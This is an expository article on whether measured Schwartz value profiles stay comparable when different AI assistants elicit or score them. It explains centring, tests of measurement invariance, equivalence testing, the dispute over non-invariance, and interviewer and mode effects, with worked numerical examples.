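# Stability of measured human value profiles when AI systems elicit them or are built on them

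## What a value profile is and where AI enters its measurement

A value profile is a set of scores showing how highly a person prioritizes values such as security, achievement or care for others, relative to one another. Psychologists have long measured these profiles with fixed questionnaires. AI systems can now ask the questions, explain them, discuss them with the respondent and calculate scores from what the respondent writes. It is therefore unclear whether a profile stays comparable when the AI system changes.

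Suppose Mara answers the same value questionnaire twice in one week, each time through a different assistant. (An assistant is the AI system that talks with the respondent, including its model version, instructions and interface.) In her first profile, care for the people close to her ranks highest and personal success ranks eighth, but in her second, personal success ranks highest.

The difference between Mara's two profiles may be random variation, since few people answer a long questionnaire in quite the same way twice. The second assistant may have explained a question in a way that made her misunderstand it. The conversation may have brought her career to mind and made success actually matter more to her, for an hour or for longer. Or it may have helped her see what she had cared about all along, in which case the second profile is better. Someone who wants to build an AI system around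 Mara's priorities should discard the first profile in that last case and the second in some of the others, but can't tell from the scores alone which case applies.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Psychologists who measure values mostly use a theory that Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. Someone who values security, for example, looks for it in a job, a neighbourhood and a government.

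Each value's importance is relative to that of the person's other values. Schwartz (2022) points out that almost any action serves some values and works against others, so the trade-off between them guides what people do. He adds that people rarely notice this trade-off, but their values come to mind when two they cherish conflict. So Mara may never have ranked her values before anyone asked her to, and a questionnaire may have no existing ranking to record.

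Schwartz arranges the values in a circle according to whether people can pursue them together. Stimulation (novelty and excitement) lies next to hedonism (pleasure) because one act, such as a trip abroad, can serve both. The same trip reduces security, which lies on the other side of the circle. People hold opposed values, but they pursue them in different acts and at different times. Neighbouring values blend into one another like colours on a colour wheel, so researchers can divide the circle wherever it suits their purpose. Schwartz first divided it into ten values. The 2012 theory has nineteen, which fall into four higher-order groups: openness to change opposite conservation, and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence.

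| Higher-order group | Refined values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power over people, power through resources |
| Conservation | Face, personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity |
| Self-transcendence | Humility, benevolence (caring), benevolence (dependability), universalism (concern for all people), universalism (nature), universalism (tolerance) |

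Hedonism, humility and face (keeping up one's public image) lie on the borders between groups. The table follows Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, in placing each with the neighbour it correlated with more strongly in most samples. When they pooled data from all 49 groups, 53,472 people in total, the nineteen values fell in exactly the predicted order. Analysed separately, 40 of the groups matched the pooled pattern on both dimensions of the map. These results describe how values go together across many people and don't show whether any one person's answers form a neat circle.

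Schwartz's circle also implies that values should change in a related pattern. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, report experimental evidence that changing one value moves its neighbours in the same direction, moves opposite values in the other direction, and leaves values at right angles unchanged. If Mara's two profiles differ in this way, a general shift in her priorities is a reasonable guess, though a slanted conversation could produce the same pattern. If only one value jumps, the wording of its questions is the first thing to check.

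### The questionnaire and centred scores

The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) measures the nineteen values with 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each value. A portrait for hedonism, for example, might describe a woman who thinks it is important to enjoy herself. Respondents rate how much the person described is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Four of the six steps are on the "like me" side, because most people think it is good to hold values and so choose answers on that side. The questionnaire never uses the word "value". Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the method is indirect because people who have never put their values into words can still recognise them when they compare themselves with someone else.

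Each of the nineteen scores is based on only three answers. Schwartz and Cieciuch estimated that reliability (the share of variation in scores that is not measurement error) averaged 0.70 for the nineteen values and 0.84 for the four groups. Humility passed their reliability threshold of 0.60 in just four of the 49 samples.

Some people rate nearly every portrait high, and others give few high ratings. Researchers correct for this by centring, which means subtracting a person's mean rating over all items from their score on each value. Suppose Ada and Ben fill in a short questionnaire on four values, with the same number of items for each value.

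| Value | Ada, raw | Ada, centred | Ben, raw | Ben, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| Self-direction | 6 | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| Security | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Power | 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 |

Ada's mean is 5 and Ben's is 3. By the raw ratings, she cares much more about power than he does. Once centred, the two profiles are the same, and power comes last for both. Borg and Bardi quote Schwartz's argument for centring, which is that researchers should measure relative importance because trade-offs between values influence behaviour. However, a centred profile can't show whether Ada really cares more about everything.

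Centring removes uniform shifts in ratings when two assistants are compared. If Mara finds the second assistant friendlier and rates every portrait half a point higher, centring removes the half point. It equalises people's average ratings but not their spread, so the claim by GESIS, a German social science institute, that centring places everyone's values on the same scale is only partly true. A person who keeps to the middle of the scale will still show smaller gaps between her values than one who uses the ends, and an assistant that encourages firm answers could widen the gaps in a profile without changing the order of its values. Centring also does not correct for an assistant that raises the ratings of only some values.

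A small change in someone's answers can easily change the order of their values. If Mara rates one portrait one step higher, the centred score of its value rises by about 0.32, which is a third of a point minus the tiny rise in her overall mean. Schwartz and Cieciuch's median scores across the 49 groups range from 0.79 for caring benevolence to −1.40 for power over people, but the highest scores are close together, and universalism as concern for all people is fifth at 0.50. For someone with scores near those medians, one step on one portrait would move that value from fifth place to first. The four higher-order groups are a safer basis for comparing one person's profiles because each draws on at least nine answers.

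### Values, attitudes and moral judgments

An attitude is a liking or dislike of a particular thing. Hanel and colleagues contrast attitudes with values, which are abstract, mostly positive and closer to a person's idea of who they are. A preference is a choice of one thing over another. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) distinguishes values from preferences and from beliefs about what is true. A moral judgment is a verdict that an act or policy is right or wrong. Only some attitudes carry moral conviction. For example, a person can hate rollercoasters without thinking they are morally wrong.

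Values help to explain all of these but don't determine them. In one experiment that Hanel and colleagues describe, values predicted people's attitudes to a social event only among those whose attitude to it expressed their values. Two people can also support the same policy because of different values. So a study of whether an assistant changed someone's view of a policy doesn't show whether that person's values changed. This matters because earlier research on AI influence mostly looked at what people think, say or produce about a particular issue, according to *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026).

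The same value means different things to different people. When researchers asked people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to think of situations in which equality is relevant, some thought of treating all children alike, others of equal pay for women and men, and others of abolishing racism. Hanel and colleagues report that, for equality and 22 other values, it was rare for more than half of the participants to give the same example. An AI assistant that uses equal pay to explain equality has picked one of these meanings for the respondent.

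### Three kinds of stability

If a thousand people answer through assistant A and then through assistant B, their results could be stable in three senses. The group's average score on a value, such as achievement, may stay the same. People may keep their rank order on a value, so that anyone who scored higher than another person on achievement through A does so again through B. Or each person may keep the order of values within their own profile, such as benevolence above achievement and achievement above tradition.

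None of these kinds of stability guarantees the others. If half the people go up by a point on achievement and half go down by a point, the mean stays the same but the rank order may change substantially. If everyone's achievement score rises by 0.4 and their other scores stay the same, the rank order is preserved but the mean rises. That uniform rise also reorders the values within some people's profiles, since anyone whose achievement score was less than 0.4 below their security score now scores higher on achievement.

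National averages are a poor guide here because they look much alike from country to country, as Hanel and colleagues note, although any large group contains people with very different priorities. An assistant that nudged every respondent toward the usual national pattern would therefore remove most of the differences between people and still pass a test of group means. A statistical office that reports averages might never notice the change, but a psychologist who correlates values with voting would, because she needs the rank order of respondents. For an AI system adapted to Mara, the order of values within her own profile matters. Any such comparison also assumes measurement equivalence, which means that people with the same underlying value have the same expected answers whichever system asks the questions.

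People's values can change and still count as stable. Rahman and colleagues describe a value hierarchy that shifts slowly over years, while the priorities active in a given judgment vary with context. Schwartz likewise allows that people's priorities at work or in the family may vary around their general priorities, which his questionnaires aim to measure by leaving the context unspecified. If one assistant chats with Mara about her job before eliciting her values and the other chats about her children, each may record a profile that is true of her in a different situation.

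### What AI systems do in the measurement

An AI system can ask the questions, reword them, discuss them, score the answers or learn from the resulting profiles.

An assistant that only asks the questions can keep every portrait word for word, but the tone, the interface, and what happens when a respondent asks for help still vary. The assistant's persona may also matter. Yun and colleagues cite research in which giving a chatbot a job identity such as "fitness coach", or instructing it to show empathy, affected how well it gathered information. That research concerned self-reported data, not value profiles.

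Respondents' requests for help with interpreting a questionnaire are a problem even without AI. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes a new 20-item scale of Schwartz's values for the European Social Survey, a long-running cross-national survey, and a pretest of the scale with 21 people in Germany. Ukrainian refugees asked the interviewers whether to describe themselves as they were before the war or as they are in the present. The team answered the question for all respondents by adding the word "now" to the introduction. If respondents asked AI assistants instead, two assistants could easily give different answers.

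The same revision replaced two-sentence items, which came in male and female versions, with items that usually have a single sentence about "this person". Sommer and colleagues write that researchers cannot directly compare scores from the old and new items. They expected the relative importance of the values to stay largely stable, but had no data yet to check it. Their revision was one documented change, made after consultations with national teams and a pilot in two countries, whereas an AI assistant that adapts the portraits to each respondent makes many changes, possibly with nobody checking them. Even small differences in wording can matter. The PVQ-RR asks respondents how much the portrayed person is like them, rather than how much they are like that person, because Schwartz and Cieciuch think the second direction might draw attention to parts of the self-image that have nothing to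 do with values.

A discussion leaves even more up to the assistant. Rahman and colleagues observe that an assistant told to leave the decision to the user still chooses which considerations to raise and how much attention to give each. In their experiment with three assistants, people's reported priorities shifted briefly toward personal interests.

An AI system can also produce a profile without showing the respondent any portraits, by using a scoring model to turn the person's text or conversation into value scores. Yun and colleagues took the messages that 20 people had exchanged with a chatbot over a month and had an AI predict their PVQ-RR answers. The predictions agreed moderately with the participants' own answers at the level of whole values, but were too high on self-direction and too low on tradition. These scores depend on the scoring model, its instructions and the topics that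 happened to come up. For example, a devout person may never mention religion to a chatbot.

Developers can then use the profiles in AI systems, as training data or as a stored description of the user. Any bias introduced during elicitation then affects how the system treats people. It could also affect later measurements. If an assistant trained on last year's profiles conducts this year's interviews and leans toward the priorities in its training data, the new profiles will look stable partly because of the assistant's influence.

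An update to the underlying model can affect all of these roles. A provider may replace the model behind an assistant while the name, the interface and the researcher's instructions stay the same. Nobody tells the respondents, and the researchers may not know either unless they fixed and recorded the model version. If the replacement happens between March and June, someone who answers in both months has talked to two assistants, as Mara did, but without two chat windows to show it. If the new model draws slightly different answers, the June results will look like a change in people's values. A larger sample would not help, since everyone in the second wave would have used the same new model.

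## How to test whether two sets of value scores are comparable

Suppose 500 people answer the PVQ-RR through assistant A and another 500 through B, and the average for caring benevolence is 0.2 higher under B. The people who talked to B may care more about those close to them. Or one of the three portraits for that value may get higher ratings under B for an unrelated reason, such as a warmer explanation of what it means. Tests of measurement equivalence (usually called measurement invariance) use the fact that these two cases produce different patterns of answers to the separate portraits, even when the averages are the same. Psychologists developed these tests to compare countries, languages and survey modes, and researchers can use them to compare two assistants in the same way.

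### The measurement model

All of these tests start from a model of how a person comes to give an answer:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error

The underlying value is how much the person really prioritises something, such as caring benevolence, and it cannot be observed directly. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the underlying value rises by one unit. The intercept is the predicted answer when the underlying value is zero, so a portrait that nearly everyone easily identifies with has a high intercept. Error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word or a passing mood.

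Suppose the three portraits count equally, each has a loading of 1, and B's explanation raises the first portrait's intercept by 0.6. The scale mean then rises by 0.2 even though nobody's values differ.

| | Average under A | Under B, one faulty portrait | Under B, a real rise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait 1 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Portrait 2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Portrait 3 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
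| Scale mean | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Centring removes only 0.01 of the false rise.

The last column also shows the main weakness of the approach. If an assistant flattered people into rating all three portraits 0.2 higher, it would produce the same numbers, and the model's estimate of benevolence would rise even though people's values had not changed. The tests can detect an item that behaves differently from the other items for the same value, but not a bias that all of them share.

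The choice of units can cause a smaller problem. An underlying value has no natural scale, so researchers take one from an item. Cieciuch and Davidov (2015), in *Establishing Measurement Invariance Across Online and Offline Samples*, fix one item's loading at 1 and its intercept at 0 in every group. If researchers choose portrait 1 as that item, benevolence will appear 0.6 higher under B, and portraits 2 and 3 will both appear 0.6 too low.

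### Configural, metric and scalar equivalence

Researchers test equivalence in steps, and each step requires more parts of the model to be the same in every group. The table follows the classification in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023).

| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which value | Nothing yet |
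| Metric | Also the loadings | How the value varies with other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also the average level of the value |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The same as at the scalar level |

In the example, metric equivalence holds but scalar equivalence fails. A researcher could still compare how fast benevolence rises with age among users of A and users of B, but could not use the scores to determine which group is more benevolent.

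To judge whether a level holds, researchers fit the model with and without the extra restriction and check how much worse the fit becomes. In large samples, the traditional chi-square test rejects equivalence because of trivial differences, so in 2002 Cheung and Rensvold proposed using the comparative fit index (CFI) instead. The CFI measures how much better a model fits than one in which all items are unrelated, and its best score is 1. Metric equivalence holds if the CFI falls by no more than about 0.01 when researchers make the loadings equal, and the same limit applies when they then make the intercepts equal. Cieciuch and Davidov's tutorial lists limits for two other measures, the RMSEA and the SRMR, where higher numbers mean a worse fit. For samples above 300, the RMSEA may rise by less than 0.015, and the SRMR by less than 0.03 at the metric step and 0.01 at the scalar step.

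The 0.01 rule is a convention, and whether it catches a faulty portrait depends on how many others are in the model. If the earlier example has 500 people per assistant, a standard deviation of 1.2 for each portrait, and correlations of 0.45 among the three, the reliability is 0.71, close to the PVQ-RR's average. By a rough calculation, the CFI then falls by about 0.14 when the researcher tests caring benevolence alone, far over the limit. When she tests all 57 portraits in one model, the same faulty portrait lowers the CFI by about 0.007 at most, and the questionnaire passes.

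Testing one value at a time can't show, at the configural step, whether the three portraits for that value belong together under assistant B. *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values*, which applied the questionnaire in several regions of Russia, points out that a configural model with three items fits perfectly by definition. It seems sensible to fit one model for the whole questionnaire as well as the nineteen small ones.

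Full equivalence is rare in survey data, so many researchers settle for partial equivalence, which requires at least two items per value with equal loadings and (for comparing averages) equal intercepts. Portraits 2 and 3 meet this condition. The researcher lets the intercept of portrait 1 differ, and the model correctly estimates no difference in benevolence. Leitgöb and colleagues mention a few studies that found two items insufficient, and a detailed 2019 simulation in which partial equivalence did well under various conditions. But partial equivalence corrects only the averages inside the model. The ordinary scale score, the plain mean of three answers, is still 0.2 too high under B, and an AI product would probably use that score. Correcting it would require dropping portrait 1 under both assistants.

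Most applied studies skip strict equivalence because group comparisons don't directly depend on it, but it deserves more attention when interpreting a single person's profile. Suppose B's explanation raises the rating of portrait 1 by 0.6 for half its users and lowers it by 0.6 for the other half, regardless of their values. The intercept doesn't change and scalar equivalence holds, but Mara's benevolence score is 0.2 too high or too low. In the model, the only change is that the portrait's error variance rises by 0.36.

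### Why the tests use raw answers

Value profiles consist of centred scores, but the tests have to use the raw answers. Each person's 57 centred answers add up to zero, so any 56 of them determine the last. The covariance matrix of such data therefore has no inverse, and the usual estimation method needs one. The nineteen centred value scores have the same problem.

Dropping one item would make the matrix invertible again, but centring would still distort the correlations between values. When k scores with equal variances must add up to zero, their average correlation is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.06 for nineteen values and −0.33 for four. The subtraction would produce these negative correlations even if people's values were unrelated. The measurement model also assumes that each answer depends on one value alone, but each centred answer contains a small share of the other 56. If B inflates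 the answer to a single power portrait, the centred answers for all nineteen values shift slightly.

Researchers concerned that some people rate every value high can include that tendency in the model instead of subtracting it from the scores. *Measurement equivalence of Schwartz's refined value structure across countries* (Lilleoja, Dobewall and colleagues, 2016) does this by letting each raw answer depend on both the value it is meant to measure and a general factor for response style. Once the raw items have passed the comparability test, centring the scores for the profiles does no harm.

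### Finding the faulty items

A failed test of scalar equivalence doesn't by itself identify the portrait responsible. For that, researchers test for differential item functioning, which occurs when people with the same underlying value give systematically different answers in different groups. One version pools all respondents and adds the assistant to the measurement model:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + b × assistant + error

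The assistant variable is 0 for A and 1 for B. A second equation lets the assistant affect the underlying value too, so b captures only the difference that the value doesn't explain. In the example, b is 0.6 for portrait 1 and zero for the others. This version needs smaller samples than comparing separate models for each group, according to Leitgöb and colleagues, but it assumes equal loadings unless the researcher adds another term. On the assumptions above, about 50 people per assistant would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.6 in one portrait. Detecting a shift of 0.2 would take about 470 per assistant, or about 1,000 if the researcher screens all 57 portraits and corrects for the number of tests.

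The alignment method (unrelated to AI alignment) automates the search. It first lets each group have its own loadings and intercepts, so many explanations fit the data equally well. Benevolence may be the same under both assistants, with portrait 1 too high by 0.6 under B, or it may be 0.6 higher under B, with the other two portraits too low by 0.6. The method chooses the explanation with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty for each difference is roughly its square root. One difference of 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.77, and two give 1.55. A compromise, in which benevolence rises by 0.2 and the portraits are off by 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2, gives 1.53. The method therefore attributes the difference to portrait 1, which is correct.

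The method would give the wrong answer if B had inflated the scores on two of the three portraits by 0.6. The simplest explanation would then be that benevolence rose by 0.6 and the score on the third portrait is too low. Leitgöb and colleagues state the general condition that the true pattern must also be the simplest one that fits. Their rule of thumb is that fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts should differ, although the method has also worked when half of them differed. An assistant that explains every portrait in its own style could easily break this condition.

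Approximate Bayesian equivalence is for cases with many tiny differences and no large one. Rather than requiring two intercepts to be equal, the researcher assumes that their difference comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a small variance, such as 0.01. With that variance, the standard deviation is 0.1, so the model readily allows differences of up to about 0.2 and pulls larger ones towards zero. If one portrait deviates strongly, the model underestimates its deviation and shifts the estimates for the sound portraits away from their true values. Simulations haven't settled which variance to use, and a larger one makes the test easier to pass.

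Both methods were developed in response to surveys with very many groups. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, note that researchers had considered equivalence unrealistic in such data. With two assistants, the methods probably add little to a partial-equivalence model built by hand. They would be more useful for comparing a dozen model versions. To generalise to untested assistants, a researcher would have to treat the tested ones as a sample from a larger population in a multilevel model, which requires a rough minimum of 30 to 50 groups.

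All the group methods assume that each group contains different people. If the same people answer through both assistants, their errors on the same portrait are likely to correlate, so the researcher needs a version of the model for repeated measurements. Changes in loadings or intercepts may then also reflect response shift, a change in how people understand or use the scale.

### Showing that a difference is small

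If the portraits work identically under assistants A and B, the two average scores are comparable, but they may still be far apart. To claim that switching assistants doesn't change the averages, a researcher needs an equivalence test. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because even a large difference can be non-significant in a small study.

The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests to check whether two averages differ by less than a margin, say 0.15 points, which the researcher fixes before seeing the data. One test checks whether the data rule out a difference of −0.15 or lower, and the other whether they rule out 0.15 or higher. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the averages count as equivalent. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies between −0.15 and 0.15 gives the same result. Suppose B's average is 0.04 higher, with a standard error of 0.05. The interval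 runs from −0.04 to 0.12, so the averages count as equivalent. With a standard error of 0.20, it runs from −0.29 to 0.37, and the study has shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

The required samples are large but feasible. With a margin of a fifth of a standard deviation and no true difference, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about 430 people per assistant. If the same people answer through both assistants, and their two scores correlate at 0.7, about 130 people are enough. Testing the whole profile requires more people, because nineteen independent tests with an 80% chance each would all succeed only about 1% of the time. Raising the joint chance to 80% would take about 870 people per assistant.

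Choosing the margin is harder than running the test. The highest value scores are usually so close together that a margin of 0.3 would allow a different value to come first. That margin is too wide for an AI system adapted to Mara's top value.

Unlike the item tests, this procedure works on centred scores, because it handles one value at a time and needs no factor model. But it can't replace the item tests. If B raised one benevolence portrait by 0.6 and lowered another by 0.6, the averages would match exactly even though two of the three portraits had shifted.

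### Schwartz's questionnaires across countries and survey modes

Versions with more items have generally done better across countries. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) summarise earlier results in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*. With the European Social Survey's 21-item version, researchers could statistically distinguish only seven values, because some neighbours on the circle merged, and those seven reached metric but not scalar equivalence. In a comparison of Poland and Germany, the 40-item version reached scalar equivalence for every value except stimulation. Partial equivalence requires two equal items per value, and these are easier to find when each value has more items.

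For the 57-item questionnaire, Cieciuch and colleagues used data from 3,011 people in eight countries, with 201 to 547 people per country. The exact method had established metric equivalence for all nineteen values but scalar equivalence for only ten. On the same data, the approximate Bayesian method established scalar equivalence for all nineteen. The nine additional values passed because this method allows small differences. The analysis also left out nine items that had performed poorly in an earlier study, which reduced nine of the values to two items each. The samples were mostly young, and all had more women than men.

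Schwartz and Cieciuch found configural and metric equivalence for almost all values in their 49 cultural groups. That is enough to compare what the values correlate with across groups, but not enough to compare their averages.

Scores from other value surveys may be less comparable. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, measured how closely ten language models' answers matched those of 50,116 European Social Survey respondents. In choosing their data, they cite a warning that value orientations in the World Values Survey lack even configural and metric equivalence outside advanced post-industrial democracies. They describe the evidence of equivalence as stronger for the European survey's Schwartz items. If a language model seems closer to one country's values than another's, the questionnaire may therefore account for part of the difference.

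There is less evidence on survey modes. *Testing for measurement equivalence of human values across online and paper-and-pencil surveys* reports on 250 people who completed the 21-item version, half online and half on paper. Configural, metric and scalar equivalence all held, but the averages of the underlying values differed between the two samples. Differences in age and education may partly explain this. Two samples of 125 also provide only weak evidence that the items work the same way in both modes, and the usual limits for changes in fit are meant for more than 300 people.

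Lilleoja and colleagues tested the revised questionnaire on much larger samples, with 1,954 Estonians answering online and 1,309 on paper. After accounting for response style, they concluded that researchers can combine the two sets of data. Under the same model, Estonians could be compared with a Finnish sample with small limitations, but the model didn't hold well in a sample of 253 Ethiopians. Switching from paper to screen therefore affected the measurement less than moving to a distant culture did, although the Ethiopian sample also differed in age and was three-quarters men. *Value Orientations in Russia*, a study outside Schwartz's framework, found that its measures of choice and equality were equivalent across online and face-to-face surveys.

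Both Schwartz studies compared only modes in which respondents fill in the questionnaire themselves. One experiment in Leitgöb and colleagues' review found scalar equivalence among self-completed modes, but not between these and modes with an interviewer. The difference between a web form and a talking assistant is more like the second comparison. Answers given on different devices were equivalent when respondents picked from a list of buttons, but not when they marked a point on a continuous line. Scores from two assistants that display the six answers differently might therefore fail an equivalence test even if neither assistant explains the questions.

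### The dispute over whether non-equivalence matters

Scalar equivalence fails so often across countries that some researchers doubt the test more than the data. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that much non-equivalence comes from the arithmetic of closed-ended scales, so a failed test does not always mean that cultures understand the items differently. When a group's average lies near the end of a scale, its answers have little room to vary, which limits how strongly the items can correlate.

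Suppose people in two countries answer the same two yes-or-no items. In the first country, half agree with both items and the other half with neither, so the correlation between the items is 1. In the second, half agree with the first item and 90% with the second, and everyone who agrees with the first also agrees with the second. These respondents are just as consistent, but the correlation is only about 0.33, the highest possible with those rates of agreement. A factor analysis that treats the answers as ordinary numbers would find the items more weakly related in the second country, even though nobody there misunderstood them.

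Welzel prefers to judge a measure by whether it correlates with other variables as theory predicts. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complained that scholars who treat internal coherence as the gold standard reject measures with strong links to their expected correlates. Psychologists call the measurement model above reflective because it assumes that the value causes the answers, which should therefore correlate. Welzel's approach fits a formative view, in which the answers make up the value, much as income and education make up an index of social status, and need not correlate.

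Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that Welzel and his co-authors offer too little theory for the formative view and ignore how hard it is to validate such an index. They answer the arithmetic argument by pointing out that factor models for ordered categories already exist. These models assume a continuous tendency behind each answer and estimate the thresholds at which people move from one answer to the next. In the yes-or-no example, the second item has a lower threshold in the second country, and the underlying correlation is 1 in both. Meuleman and colleagues also object that links with other variables can't establish comparability, because comparing those links across countries already assumes that the scores are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) agree with Welzel that researchers can apply single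 tools such as group factor analysis too narrowly, but argue in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* that the expected links may themselves result from bias.

*Against the Mainstream*, the rejoinder by Welzel and his co-authors, especially criticizes the mainstream version of group factor analysis and argues that differences in group averages on closed-ended scales produce non-equivalence. The arithmetic is correct for models that treat answers as ordinary numbers. The ordered-category models seem a good reply to this objection, at least where enough people choose each answer to estimate the thresholds.

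Scores are sometimes non-equivalent because respondents understood the questions differently, and researchers can check this by asking them what they had in mind. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a survey of 3,695 people in six countries that asked what "civil disobedience" meant to them. Only Canadians and Americans associated it with violence. Another study in their review found that failures of scalar equivalence coincided with substantial differences in how people understood the concepts. Researchers don't yet know how often such differences explain non-equivalence.

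Welzel's main objection depends on the groups having different averages, so it is much weaker when researchers randomly assign people to one of two assistants. These groups start with the same values apart from chance, and the problem could return only if an assistant pushed answers towards one end of the scale. A clear failure of equivalence would then be hard to attribute to anything except the assistants. Random assignment also lets the researcher compare the average answer to each portrait under A and B directly, without relying on the reflective view. In the example, this comparison would reveal the 0.6 on portrait 1 without any factor model.

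Welzel's preferred check, applied here by testing whether benevolence scores predict volunteering equally well under both assistants, would miss a constant shift in B's scores. Adding 0.2 to everyone's score leaves every correlation unchanged, but all the profiles from B would still overstate benevolence. The check suits a psychologist who relates values to voting among users of one assistant, but it offers little protection to anyone who compares averages across assistants or carries Mara's profile over from A to B. Fischer and colleagues' worry also applies, since an assistant that encourages people to present themselves as caring could raise both their benevolence ratings and the volunteering they report.

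On Meuleman and colleagues' view, a researcher should test the portraits before comparing assistants. AI complicates this advice too, because an assistant can make answers more coherent without making them more accurate. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had the models fill in questionnaires about work. The simulated answers varied less than the employees' own (the standard deviation within each respondent was 0.79, compared with 1.19) and tended to be over-coherent, which makes a scale look more reliable than it is. The respondents were simulated and the questionnaires didn't measure values, but an assistant that explained all three benevolence portraits as versions of one idea could raise the loadings of real people's answers in the same way. The equivalence test would correctly detect a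 difference from the paper questionnaire, but the assistant's version would look like the better instrument. To decide which version to keep, a researcher would need to follow Welzel's advice and use evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as what the respondents later did.

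## The case that an AI interviewer is one more survey mode

Survey researchers have moved between doorstep interviews, telephone calls, paper forms and web pages, and each move changed some answers. A mode effect is a difference in answers caused by how a questionnaire reaches people rather than by what they think. On one view, an AI interviewer is another survey mode. A respondent, on this view, has the same value profile whichever assistant interviews them, each assistant adds some error, and the researcher's job is to estimate that error and subtract it.

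Treating an AI interviewer as one more survey mode requires no new theory of what a value is, and it lets researchers use methods that already work for older modes. It also gives a reason to expect AI to do better than human interviewers, because a survey company can have one assistant ask everyone the same question in the same words but can't train a hundred people to behave identically.

### What interviewers do to answers

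An interviewer effect occurs when people's answers depend on who interviews them. One interviewer explains a portrait when the respondent hesitates and another waits, so people who had the same interviewer give slightly more similar answers than people who didn't. Suppose 20 interviewers talk to 50 people each, and differences between interviewers account for 2% of the variation in benevolence scores. The variance of the overall average then grows by a factor of

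1 + (interviews per interviewer − 1) × share of variation between interviewers

which is 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98. The 1,000 interviews are worth about 505 interviews without interviewer effects.

A single assistant with fixed instructions would remove most of these differences within a survey, but its own influence would remain. If benevolence scores have a standard deviation of one point, a typical interviewer in the example shifts answers by 0.14 points. Some interviewers shift answers up and others down, so across 20 interviewers the shifts mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.03 points in the average. If one assistant shifts everyone's answers by 0.14 points, the average is off by the full 0.14, and the error can't be detected from the survey data because the shift is the same for everyone. To do better than the team, the assistant would have to shift answers by less than about 0.03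 points, under a quarter of a typical interviewer's shift. The shift becomes a problem when someone compares that survey with a later one that used a different assistant.

Human interviewers also introduce social desirability bias, which doesn't cancel out because respondents want to look good in front of other people. In a value questionnaire, this would presumably raise scores for benevolence and lower scores for power over people, and centring wouldn't remove either shift. People disclose more sensitive information on a web form than to an interviewer, so an AI interviewer might reduce the bias if respondents don't care how they look to it. *Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Interviews by a Virtual Agent* (Yun, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues, 2024) describes two relevant experiments. In one, people who thought a virtual agent was automated were less afraid to disclose things about themselves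 than people who thought a human controlled it. In the other, people told a conversational agent more about sensitive behaviour than they told a human, but they disclosed less when the agent seemed to understand them. If the second result still holds, people may answer a more capable assistant more as they would answer a human.

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree regardless of the question. Every portrait in the PVQ-RR describes someone who holds the value, so a respondent who agrees with everything scores high on all nineteen values, and centring removes most of the excess. Other questionnaires include opposing statements, and a person who agrees both that the local police do a good job and that they do a bad one is probably agreeing out of habit. *Assessing mode effects in a national crime victimization survey* used a balanced scale of this kind to compare telephone answers with mail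 and web answers.

### How attitude scales behaved in older modes

The best evidence for treating modes as a manageable problem concerns attitudes. Klausch, Hox and Schouten (2013), in *Measurement Effects of Survey Mode on the Equivalence of Attitudinal Rating Scale*, used a large experiment to compare face-to-face, telephone, paper and web surveys. Their factor model treated the answers as ordered categories, as Meuleman and colleagues recommend in their reply to Welzel. All the questions worked differently depending on whether an interviewer asked them or respondents filled in the survey themselves. The two kinds of survey measured on different scales and had different systematic bias, and the answers given without an interviewer contained less random error. Paper and web surveys did not differ from each other in these ways, and neither did face-to-face and telephone surveys.

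This result supports the mode view because it suggests that a new mode may behave like one of two known types. A text assistant that only displays the portraits might behave like a web survey, and one that talks like an interviewer. But Klausch and colleagues also concluded that modes mainly produce systematic effects that shift several items equally. Item tests alone miss such shifts, so a researcher needs an experiment to find them. Klausch and colleagues advise great care in combining attitude surveys conducted with and without interviewers.

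The gap between the two types may not always be large. *The Impact of Survey Mode Design and Questionnaire Length on Measurement Quality* compared face-to-face interviews with mail and web questionnaires in the German sample of the European Values Study. Although the survey is named for values, the test covered 140 items in 25 attitude scales. Data quality was similar across the designs, with some qualifications.

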